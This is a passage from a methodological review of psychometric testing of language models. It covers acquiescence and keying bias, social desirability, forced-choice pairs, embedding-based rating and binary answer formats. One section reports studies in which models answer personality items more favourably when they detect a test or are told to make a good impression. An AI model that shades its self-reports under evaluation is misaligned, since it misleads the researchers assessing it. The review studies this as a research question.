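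*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, and *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait component *θ* is the respondent's position on whatever the instrument measures. The response-bias component *b* is positive for a respondent who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree. The term *ε* includes anything specific to the item.

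A respondent's average answer is then *θ* + *b* on the forward-keyed items and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on the reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. If *F* and *R* are the two averages before recoding, the estimates are

trait = *m* + ½(*F* − *R*)

bias = ½(*F* + *R*) − *m*.

The table applies them to the four respondents from the trust scale and adds one who always answers 2.

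| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Always answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Answers at random (on average) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Trusts people strongly | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

On a chart with the trait on the horizontal axis and the bias on the vertical axis, the respondent who always answers 4 is directly above the centre. The one who trusts people strongly is far to the right, at zero bias. When Meyer and colleagues plotted their data this way, people spread out along the trait axis and models along the bias axis.

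### How much of the variation is bias

To put a number on this pattern, the researchers correlated the forward and reverse means across respondents. Suppose trait and bias vary independently, with variances *T* and *B*. The covariance of the two means is *B* − *T*, because the bias moves them together and the trait moves them apart. Each mean has a variance of *T* + *B*, apart from item-level noise that largely averages out over dozens of items. The correlation is therefore

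*ρ* = (*B* − *T*) / (*B* + *T*),

and the bias share of the variance is

*B* / (*T* + *B*) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

People who agree more with the worry items for neuroticism usually agree less with the calm items. The correlation between the two sets of items is −0.82 across people, which gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool", and the correlation across models is +0.68, which gives a bias share of 84%. The 95% confidence interval for the models' correlation is +0.51 to +0.80, which corresponds to a bias share of about 76% to 90%.

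The other four traits show the same contrast. The models' correlations range from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion, while the human correlations are all −0.69 or lower. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every item lowers the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The bias share is still roughly 78% to 87%, so the result doesn't depend on those five models.

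### Why one-directional scales look reliable

Psychologists usually check whether a scale's items belong together by seeing how strongly the answers correlate. A common summary is Cronbach's alpha. For *n* items with a mean correlation of *r* after recoding, Meyer and colleagues calculate it as

alpha = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A high alpha is easy to mistake for evidence of a trait. In the response equation, the recoded answer to an item is *θ* + *kb*, plus noise. Two items with the same keying have a covariance of *T* + *B*, while two with opposite keying have a covariance of *T* − *B*. If *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items, the average over all pairs in a long scale is approximately

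mean covariance = *T* + *B*(1 − 2*p*)².

The bias has its full effect when all the items are forward-keyed, raising the correlations exactly as a trait would, and has no effect when half are reverse-keyed.

The next table shows this calculation for a ten-item scale, using the bias shares for neuroticism. In both groups, trait and bias variance add up to 1 and the noise variance is 0.64. With that noise variance, a one-directional scale has a mean correlation of 0.61, the average that Meyer and colleagues observed for models on such scales.

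| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Models: mean correlation | Models: alpha | People: mean correlation | People: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

With no reverse-keyed items, the two groups look equally reliable, although one group's answers reflect mostly bias and the other's mostly the trait. Including two reverse-keyed items reduces the models' mean correlation by more than half. In the balanced version, 25 of the 45 item pairs have opposite keying, so the bias slightly lowers the mean correlation instead of canceling out. If the trait variance is small enough, alpha can become negative.

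The real instruments behaved much like this. Across all 29, the models' mean correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.95). For people, the relationship was much weaker (−0.41). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally consider very good. On balanced scales, their mean correlation between items was near zero and alpha went as low as −0.52.

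The 29 instruments also differ in topic, length and type of task, any of which could affect how consistent the answers are. But people took the same instruments, and the models were more consistent than people on the one-directional ones and less consistent on the balanced ones. A better-made instrument should have produced more consistent answers from both people and models. A high alpha on a one-directional scale is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait, and researchers who relied on such scales would have to repeat their tests with balanced ones.

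### Prompting, size and negation

Meyer and colleagues repeated the comparison across instruments under ten conditions. They varied whether a model could see the preceding items, whether they took its answer from generated text or from the option probabilities, and whether the response scale ran in the usual direction. The correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 and hardly differed between models above and below the median size of 7.5 billion parameters.

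Reversing the scale is a weaker test than it may seem. If a model tends to choose high numbers, reversing the scale for every item turns its agreement into disagreement on all of them, so the biases change sign but still vary just as much between models. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale for only half the items, which nobody had yet tried. This would cancel a tendency to choose certain numbers or positions without requiring new items. It wouldn't cancel a tendency to choose the word "agree", which a model could do whichever way the scale runs.

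Braun's results raise another doubt, because some of his models apparently misread "disagree". A model that overlooks a negation answers a reverse-keyed item as if it were forward-keyed, and the equation would count that as bias. Meyer and colleagues therefore recalculated the personality correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. The same pattern appeared on the Barratt impulsiveness scale, where only 1 of 30 items contains an explicit negation. Misread negations therefore can't explain much of the bias, although a weak model might still fail to recognise that keeping one's cool is the opposite of worrying.

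In Decisions from Description, one of the gambling tasks, the label of the risky gamble depends on whether the problem involves gains or losses. People often avoid risks when they can win money and take them when they can lose it. A model that had picked up this pattern would seem to prefer one label, so this task can't distinguish the pattern from a real label preference.

### Commercial models

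The researchers tested the ten commercial models in April and May 2026: three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, and one model each from Google and xAI. These models were less biased than the open models on average, though the difference was statistically significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open models.

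Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. Correlations between the absolute size of the bias and the log of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate benefit of size could easily have gone undetected.

How the commercial models compare with people depends on the benchmark. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell between the two on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also compared them with the average of all the human answers, which was less biased on every trait, and concluded that even the most capable models are outside the human range. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise from people's answers. But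 averaging also removes real biases, because one person's tendency to agree offsets another's tendency to disagree, so the average of thousands of people is less biased than most of the people in it.

A biased model's profile depends on which items a researcher uses. Its score on the forward-keyed items alone differs from its score on the reverse-keyed items alone by twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues compared the two profiles on the 14 instruments that allowed it. On their summary measure of bias, the average human profile scored 0.09, while the commercial models averaged 0.23 and the open models averaged 0.48.

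The models were also less biased on the personality traits (0.30) than on the risk instruments (0.51). The researchers suspect that the training data contain more about personality tests. If so, the smaller bias does not necessarily mean that the models have more of a personality. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that models familiar with a questionnaire can reproduce profiles described in the scientific literature. A model that recognises an item as reverse-keyed could answer it consistently from that knowledge alone.

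### A stable bias in both directions

Random answers would put a model near zero on the bias axis. Meyer and colleagues measured biases too large to come from random answers, and each model's bias was stable in size and direction. The biases were most stable within one questionnaire or one type of test, and less stable between questionnaires and gambling tasks. This fits the earlier evidence from yes/no questions, where the bias depended on the set of questions as well as on the model.

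Simple acquiescence doesn't fit either. If all models tended to agree with everything, their biases would all be positive, but they lie on both sides of zero. The conclusion was different when researchers had tested only a few models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and compared them with about a million people. They measured an "agree bias", which they calculated by subtracting the mean of the recoded reverse-keyed answers from the mean of the forward-keyed ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, this is

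*F* − (6 − *R*) = *F* + *R* − 6,

or exactly twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation.

All three models leaned toward agreement. GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 corresponds to a bias of +0.3, and the other two models' agree bias of 1.5 corresponds to +0.75. GPT-4 was more biased than 89% of people. Some models in the larger and newer set of 56 lean toward disagreement, so correcting every model for too much agreement would increase the bias in those models.

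Meyer and colleagues take the fact that some models lean toward agreement and others away from it as a sign that the bias doesn't come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They argue that training a model to please its users should push every model toward agreement. This argument is weaker than their measurements, because developers train their models differently, and one method might make a model agree too readily while another makes it wary of agreeing. The study also included no base models, so it can't show what this training changed. In Llama 2, preference training seems to have removed most of the excess agreement, so the training can have a large effect.

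### A trait that every model shares

The correlation test depends only on differences between models. For example, 56 models could all be clearly agreeable, with traits around 4.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, while their biases had a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between their forward and reverse means would then be (0.25 − 0.01)/(0.25 + 0.01), or +0.92, and the bias share would be 96%. Yet each model would have a strong trait, which averaging over a balanced scale would reveal.

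Meyer and colleagues report that the models cluster near the midpoint of the trait axis, whichever trait the items measure, so the result can't be explained by the 56 models having similar and pronounced personalities. When the models answered one item at a time, the part of their scores that followed the keying was small on average and varied little.

However, a trait estimate near the midpoint can also occur when a model has a preference about the content but gives some of its answers out of habit. The response equation adds the bias to the trait, but a habit may instead replace some of the answers, as in the earlier examples with option labels. The trait estimate then shrinks toward the midpoint, as the mean did when a partly habitual model answered a scale and its reversal. The bias estimate is the share of habitual answers times the habitual answer's distance from the midpoint.

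Suppose a model answers 5 out of habit half the time and otherwise answers according to a trait score of 4.6. Its trait estimate is 3.8 and its bias estimate is +1. If the habitual answer is 3 instead, the trait estimate is still 3.8, but the bias estimate is zero. A habit of choosing the middle therefore moves the trait estimate toward the midpoint without affecting the bias estimate. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation has no term for this habit or for extreme responding.

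A habit of choosing middle answers can't by itself produce the positive correlations. If it affects all models equally, it shrinks their differences in trait and in bias by the same factor, so the bias share stays the same. But it could partly explain why the models' traits look so neutral. This is a realistic possibility because Rupprecht and colleagues measured large shifts toward the middle after adding a middle option.

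If habits replace answers, models with a larger bias should also have traits closer to the midpoint. If bias and trait add together, the two should be unrelated, except where answers reach the end of the scale. Researchers could check this with the cleaned data that Meyer and colleagues have published.

### Answers that make a good impression

Social desirability, the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression, is a rival explanation for what models say about themselves. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items they put in one prompt. Each batch of items went into a new chat. GPT-4's scores changed dramatically:

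| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved toward the end of the scale that people consider more desirable. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta shifted in the same direction, and larger and newer models generally shifted more. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them or changing the temperature made little difference.

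Salecha and colleagues think that the models adjust their answers when they detect a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, even with only one item in the prompt, had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five items at once. This supports the explanation because, with a single item, GPT-4 had no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

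To test whether acquiescence caused the shift, the researchers reworded the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed, mostly by adding negations. GPT-4's scores still shifted toward the desirable end, but only by 0.37 points, compared with 0.76 when every item was forward-keyed. If the model had merely agreed more in longer prompts, its scores would have shifted in opposite directions in the two versions, so acquiescence can't fully explain the shift.

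It is less clear that acquiescence explains the difference between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed versions. In the response equation, the bias raises forward-keyed scores and lowers reverse-keyed ones by the same amount, so the original questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should give a result in between. But its shift of 0.82 was larger than that of either version. Something else must have weakened the reverse-keyed version, and the added negations are an obvious candidate.

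Meyer and colleagues reply that social desirability can't be the bias they measured. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things". This moves the mean answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items apart, which affects the trait estimate and not the bias estimate. That is correct, but it also means that the trait estimate doesn't necessarily measure a trait. It includes anything that makes a model answer the two kinds of items in opposite ways, whether that is a disposition, a tendency to present itself favorably, or having learned how a helpful assistant should sound.

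The reply doesn't establish that the desirability effect is small. If longer prompts made all models more agreeable by the same amount, the differences between models would stay the same, so the variance in the trait component would not increase and the bias share would not fall. In Meyer and colleagues' checks, the relationship between keying and consistency stayed strong when models saw the preceding items, but this could happen even if every model's profile had become much more desirable.

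The two sets of results are compatible. Meyer and colleagues found scores near the midpoint when they gave models one item per chat, and in the same condition four of GPT-4's five scores were within about a third of a point of 3. The near-neutral profile may therefore hold only for isolated items. A complete questionnaire in one prompt can produce a profile that is far from neutral, follows the content of the items and persists under reverse-keying, but that profile may still reflect what models treat as a good answer more than how they behave.

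### Models that do or don't claim human experiences

A model that shows a bias in this equation may still be responding to the items' content. The equation only identifies answers that ignore the items' keying, and items with opposite keying can have other content in common. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both imply that the respondent has emotions. A model that declines to claim feelings might reject both and get a negative bias, while a model that readily speaks as a person might accept both and get a positive one. Meyer and colleagues note that many items presuppose a body or a will, as "I like to go to parties" does, but they raise this as a doubt about the tests, not as a source of the bias.

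In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues present evidence that models differ in this way. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, and calculated each model's score on each questionnaire. They then used principal component analysis to look for common dimensions in the scores. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, even though the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, anxiety and the need for certainty. The next dimension accounted for only 12.0%.

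To interpret this dimension, the researchers asked three psychology students to rate 300 items for properties such as how much they concern a person's inner life and how good agreeing with them would make someone look. Ratings for 289 of the items were usable. Models that scored high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and each relationship remained after controlling for the other. Together, six rated properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

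The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human, and the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%. Variance would fall if the models had disagreed about whether to claim human experiences, since describing a typical person requires no such claim. It would also fall if they all knew the typical human answer, so the overall drop doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The items where disagreement fell most included some about imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and appearance.

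Part of this dimension may be ordinary agreement. Plisiecki and colleagues derived each questionnaire's scoring weights from the models' own answers, not its official key, so a general tendency to agree could carry over from one questionnaire to the next. This explanation could hold even though models with high scores gave higher numbers on some items and lower numbers on others. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative relationships come from the BIS/BAS scales, whose standard version uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the study kept this numbering and did not recode the answers, lower numbers on these items also indicate agreement.

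The study therefore can't separate a readiness to claim experiences from a readiness to agree, and neither can Meyer and colleagues' bias estimate for personality items. Balanced items that don't describe feelings or bodies would help, such as statements about how a model handles an ambiguous request. If the bias disappeared on these items, it would mostly reflect what the model is willing to say about itself. The gambling tasks suggest that this can't be the full explanation, because a preference for option A or B involves no claim about an inner life, and the models were, if anything, more biased on those tasks.

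If models differ in how strongly they favour desirable answers, those differences may also explain some of the small trait share in Meyer and colleagues' analysis. The developer alone doesn't account for the differences, since GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 on the shared dimension and GPT-5.4 Pro, from the same developer, scored −10.3, the lowest of all 50 models.

### Reactions to single items

In the response equation, *ε* covers everything other than trait and bias, and Meyer and colleagues call it noise. In their main condition, however, the models always gave their most probable answer, so there was no random sampling. A model that agrees with "I worry about things" but not with other items about anxiety may do so every time. This reaction contributes nothing to a neuroticism score, but it depends on the item's content and can be specific to that model.

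In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured reactions of this kind by asking ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, concrete, moral or masculine a word is. They collected each rating five times because they couldn't have told a stable reaction from a chance one with a single rating. They then divided the variation in the 74.9 million ratings into four parts: differences between words on which the models agree, each model's constant tendency to rate high or low, reactions of particular models to particular words, and noise between repeats.

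On average, 32.1% of the variance came from word differences shared by all the models, and 16.9% came from model-specific responses to particular words. The rest came from constant tendencies and noise. The share from model-specific responses ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. In simulated data without such responses, it stayed below 0.033%. A model's deviations on one property were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations, so they form a model-specific pattern.

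The variation left after removing a directional bias is therefore not necessarily noise. Models can respond to content in stable, model-specific ways that don't match any of the traits in a human questionnaire. But rating whether "nurse" is a feminine word is different from holding an attitude, and Kriegmair and Wulff do not settle whether these patterns predict what models do in other tasks.

That question matters for Meyer and colleagues' recommendation to develop tests specifically for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) built such a test from the ways models' behaviour can vary and gave its 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each. The answers formed five dimensions (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity) but did not predict the models' behaviour. Items about parties and worries are therefore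 only part of the problem, since a model's description of itself can be well organised and repeatable but still predict its behaviour poorly.

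## Answer formats that avoid the agree–disagree scale

A balanced scale cancels out a model's tendency to agree, but not its tendency to give flattering answers. Another approach is to drop the agree–disagree scale. If the scale causes the biases, they should disappear when a model compares two statements, answers in its own words or chooses between two letters. Researchers have tried all three formats, and each changed the answers considerably, but part of the change came from the new format itself.

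### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave 60 statements from a Big Five personality inventory to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in two formats. In the Likert format, the models rated the accuracy of each statement from 1 to 7. In the other, called graded forced choice, the models compared the statements in 30 pairs, so there was no "agree" option to favour. An answer of 1 meant the left statement was much more accurate, 7 meant the right one was, and 4 meant they were about the same.

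A choice between "Respect others" and "Get back at others" would only test whether a model can identify the one that sounds better, so the researchers matched the pairs for desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 candidate statements from 1 to 9, 30 times each. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. An optimization program then paired statements about different traits, keeping the difference in desirability within each pair as small as possible. The largest difference was 0.18 points. One pair is "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully", both rated 9.00, and another is "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

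Each model answered as 50 invented people whose Big Five profiles the researchers specified in the prompt. It completed both formats twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

Simply counting the choices would give every respondent the same total, since a point for one trait is a point lost for another. Okada and colleagues instead estimated the traits with a statistical model in which each statement has a utility *u* = *aθ*. Here *θ* is the respondent's score on the trait, and *a* is how strongly the statement depends on it, with a negative sign for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the right and left utilities,

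*η* = (*u*ᵣ − *u*ₗ) / √2,

and the probability of an answer of *k* or higher is

*P*(answer ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*κ*ₖ − *η*)),

where the thresholds *κ*ₖ are specific to the pair. For the Likert version, they used the same formula with the utility of a single statement in place of the difference.

To measure faking, Okada and colleagues divided the average shift between the honest and fake-good scores by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 personas. In the Likert format, all 45 combinations of model and trait moved significantly in the desirable direction, by amounts similar to those in people told to fake. In the paired format, only 4 of the 45 did. The other 41 may still have shifted by more than a negligible amount, because with 50 personas and a correction for testing so many combinations, an effect has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, while they consider only effects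 up to 0.2 negligible.

Reducing faking is useful only if the scores remain meaningful, so the researchers also checked how well the honest scores matched the assigned profiles. In the paired format, most models reached a correlation of at least 0.50. The Likert format often did better, but it had the advantage of 60 answers per questionnaire, compared with 30 in the paired format.

### What the pairs can't measure

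Matching for desirability has a side effect that the published list of pairs makes visible. If emotional stability replaces neuroticism, every pair combines either two statements from the desirable ends of their traits or two from the undesirable ends. Suppose a persona's scores on all five traits rise by *c* in the desirable direction. If *a*ᵣ and *a*ₗ are the strengths of the two statements without their signs, *η* changes by

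*c*(*a*ᵣ − *a*ₗ) / √2

in the desirable pairs, and by the same amount with the opposite sign in the undesirable ones. When the two statements are equally strong, nothing changes.

Someone who is kind, diligent, outgoing, calm and curious would therefore answer these pairs much like someone who is none of those things. The fake-good instruction produced the same kind of difference in the Likert format, raising scores on all five traits. The paired scores resist faking partly because they contain little information about how favourable a profile is overall.

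The check against the assigned profiles doesn't rule this out. With every trait scored so that higher is more desirable, the personas' traits correlated at 0.31 on average. Given the published correlations, a test that perfectly measured the differences between a persona's traits, but not its overall level, would still correlate with the assigned scores at about 0.74, above the study's 0.70 threshold for a strong correlation. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Comparing personas that are high on every trait with personas that are low on every trait would be a better check.

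Models may also prefer one side. *SCOPE* (2025), which presents a method for correcting position bias, reports that on four-option questions ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on the left. This keeps a side preference from consistently favouring one trait, but with only 12 statements per trait, the preference can still distort a single profile.

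The format also has a middle option, "about the same", which is a natural answer when a model is instructed to look good and the two statements are equally flattering. If a model chose it more often under the fake-good instruction, each persona's profile would become flatter, but the average across personas would hardly change and the faking score would stay near zero. Researchers could count these answers in the study's published data.

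*GYROval* cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. Its own items carry a further risk because the second option is on average longer and more hedged, and a model could respond to those features instead of the content.

Changing the answer format doesn't change every result. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose among three strategies for handling their emotions. When the model instead rated each strategy from 1 to 5, every significant correlation between personality and strategy kept its direction. But these correlations are across characters, so a bias that affected all characters equally would leave them unchanged even if it shifted the average ratings.

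### Turning written answers into ratings

A model that answers in its own words doesn't have to choose a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to simulate market research. Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy that publishes software for the method, and the other two work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products.

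The human data came from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same question as simulated consumers with the participants' demographics. When asked directly for a number from 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. Prompts that encouraged higher answers made the distribution slightly more realistic but made the models worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

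The alternative, semantic similarity rating, works as follows:

1. The model writes a brief answer, such as "I'd probably buy it."
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers (a vector), processes this answer and five anchor sentences. The anchors range from an unlikely purchase (1) to a likely one (5).
3. The researchers calculate the cosine similarity *s*ₖ between the answer and each anchor, which is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions.
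4. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities and rescale the rest to add up to 1: *p*ₖ = (*s*ₖ − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / Σ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₘᵢₙ).
5. They repeat this with six sets of anchors and average the results.

Suppose one sentence from a simulated consumer has similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.58 to a single set of anchors for the ratings 1 to 5. Rescaling these directly to sum to 100% would give each rating between 18% and 22%, almost the uniform baseline. Subtracting the lowest similarity first gives 0%, 8%, 23%, 38% and 31%, which resembles a distribution of survey answers with a mean of 3.9.

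Maier and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, in which the model wrote an answer and a new instance of the same model turned it into a number. They compared the methods on two measures. The first is how well the average ratings reproduced people's relative preferences among the products, expressed as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The second is the similarity of the answer distributions, which is 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative shares. On this measure, a panel that always answered 3 would get a score equal to the share of people who chose 3 or lower.

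The table gives both measures, with the preference measure first. In the last three rows the prompt left out the demographic details.

| Model and product description | Direct number | Text rated by the model | Text mapped to anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 81.7% / 0.26 | 84.7% / 0.72 | 90.2% / 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, text | 89.6% / 0.36 | 69.2% / 0.64 | 82.5% / 0.84 |
| Gemini, image | 80.2% / 0.39 | 92.1% / 0.59 | 90.6% / 0.80 |
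| Gemini, text | 67.5% / 0.45 | 73.5% / 0.62 | 73.0% / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, text, no details | – | 41.2% / 0.57 | 47.4% / 0.91 |
| Gemini, text, no details | – | 58.0% / 0.62 | 57.4% / 0.91 |
| Gemini, image, no details | – | 64.3% / 0.67 | 15.5% / 0.91 |

When asked to rate products directly, the models chose 3 most of the time, but their occasional 2s and 4s followed people's preferences closely enough to reach 67% to 90% of the attainable correlation. Their strong midpoint bias hid most of the spread in the ratings, but not the order of the products.

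### A recovered attitude or an imposed spread

Maier and colleagues conclude that earlier problems with simulated respondents, such as answers that cluster in the middle, come from how researchers ask for the answer. This seems right for the middle answers, since the same models wrote texts that didn't all correspond to a rating of 3. It is less clear that the realistic distributions come from the texts.

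The last two columns of the table use the same written answers, so any difference between them comes from the conversion. For Gemini with images, the two conversions captured people's preferences about equally well, but the similarity of the distributions was 0.59 when the model rated the texts and 0.80 when the researchers mapped them to anchors. If 300 simulated consumers all wrote the sentence in the example, the mapping would still spread their answers across the scale, with 23% at 3, 38% at 4 and 31% at 5.

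The runs without demographic details came closest to the human distributions, with a score of 0.91, but captured much less of people's preferences among the products, and in one case almost none. They could match the distributions without capturing the preferences because the human surveys were so alike. The surveys' average ratings had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so one fixed distribution with the right shape would fit nearly all of them. The researchers had also adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that other surveys might give different results.

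The written answers did contain information about the products. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on half the surveys with the participants' demographics and the products' category, price tier and source, reached 65% of the attainable correlation on the other half. GPT-4o's mapped answers reached 88% without such training. The averages are therefore some guide to which products people like, but the shape of the distribution is a much weaker guide to how varied the simulated consumers were.

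In a separate test, *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) simulated 461 American soft-drink buyers with GPT-4o and gave each written answer the single rating whose anchors it resembled most, rather than spreading it over several ratings. The resulting ratings varied more than those GPT-4o gave directly, but less than real people's. Both sets of GPT-4o ratings were too favourable to the brands, so the model doesn't always choose the midpoint when asked for a number.

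The wording of the anchors also matters. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a variant of the mapping on answers that already had a correct rating. The best setting matched 9 of 17 ratings with formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied" and 14 with anchors in everyday language. On a set of 69 answers, the mapping was right about two thirds of the time, but on only 3 of the 9 questions about importance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 87% of the same 69 answers when it rated them directly. The samples are small, but the results suggest that changing the anchors can change the measured attitude even when the model's answers stay the same.

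Political surveys give little reason to prefer free text. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models that simulated American and German respondents. Restricting the model to the valid options generally predicted individual answers best, and writing an explanation or a free answer first didn't consistently help. They also changed the labels and order of the options. Among the largest models, the agreement between versions (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.76 for free text that the model then classified and 0.74 for restricted answers, but only 0.27 for first-token probabilities. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites earlier work that also found written answers more stable than first-token probabilities when the options were reordered. So writing out an answer, either freely or as one of the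 listed options, seems to reduce label and order effects.

### Two options instead of a scale

A question with only two options has no middle to choose and no endpoints to avoid. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions with two options and with a rating scale. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered as people with profiles based on a US social survey. In one experiment, they either rated 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", from 0 to 10 or chose to support or oppose them. In another, they judged 213 news headlines either on a scale from 1 to 6 or as positive or negative.

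To compare the formats, the researchers counted any scale answer above the centre as support or as positive, and randomly assigned answers at the exact centre to one of the two categories. They also varied the labels of the two options. In one version of the headline task, they replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters K and L, and each letter meant "positive" half the time.

| Format | Support for value statements | Headlines judged positive |
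|---|---|---|
| Number scale | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| "Yes" means support or positive | 60.7% | 23.2% |
| "No" means positive | – | 59.3% |
| 1 means support, 0 means oppose | 65.7% | – |
| 0 means support, 1 means oppose | 58.7% | – |
| K and L, balanced | – | 24.6% |

Support for the value statements fell by 14 percentage points when the models had to say yes or no. A preference for the word "no" can't fully explain this, since support also fell when the models answered with digits, whichever digit meant support. Swapping the digits changed support by 7 points, but the average across both assignments, 62%, was well below the scale result. People tend to shift in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say yes in a binary format than on a continuous scale.

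Lu and colleagues call the difference a negative bias in binary judgments, but for the value statements it could equally be a positive bias on the scale. If ten simulated people each give a statement 6 out of 10, their ratings convert to unanimous support. If four of them say "no" when they have to choose, either format could be the misleading one, and there is no correct answer to compare them with.

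The headlines allow such a comparison because people had rated them. The models' scale answers had no significant bias relative to these ratings, while their binary answers leaned toward "negative". But the yes/no results suggest a more specific explanation. The models said "yes" 23.2% of the time when asked whether a headline was positive and 40.7% of the time when asked whether it was negative. These percentages add up to about 64%, which is 36 points short of 100%. If a habit of saying "no" caused the shortfall, the positive share without that habit would be 23.2 out of 64, or 36%. That is close to the 39.9% from the scale and well above the 24.6% from the balanced letters.

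The letters should have removed the same habit, so the difference between the two corrected results is odd. The letters may not be neutral, given the label preferences that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, but when the letters are balanced, a constant preference for K or L pulls the result toward 50%. Without that preference, the share of positive headlines would be even lower than 24.6%.

Neutral headlines would explain the pattern better. A model can reasonably answer "no" both when asked whether a neutral headline is positive and when asked whether it is negative. With only two letters to choose from, it has to pick one or the other, and these models may have chosen "positive" only for clearly positive headlines. On the six-point scale, the neutral headlines would divide between 3 and 4, so about half would count as positive. Adding half of the missing 36% to the 23.2% gives 41%,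 almost exactly the scale result. Lu and colleagues could test this by checking whether the answers changed mainly on headlines that people had rated near the middle. If so, the models still judged headlines neutral without a middle option, and the answer format only determined whether those headlines counted as positive or negative.

### Simulated people and the model's own attitudes

Each format trades some sources of error for others.

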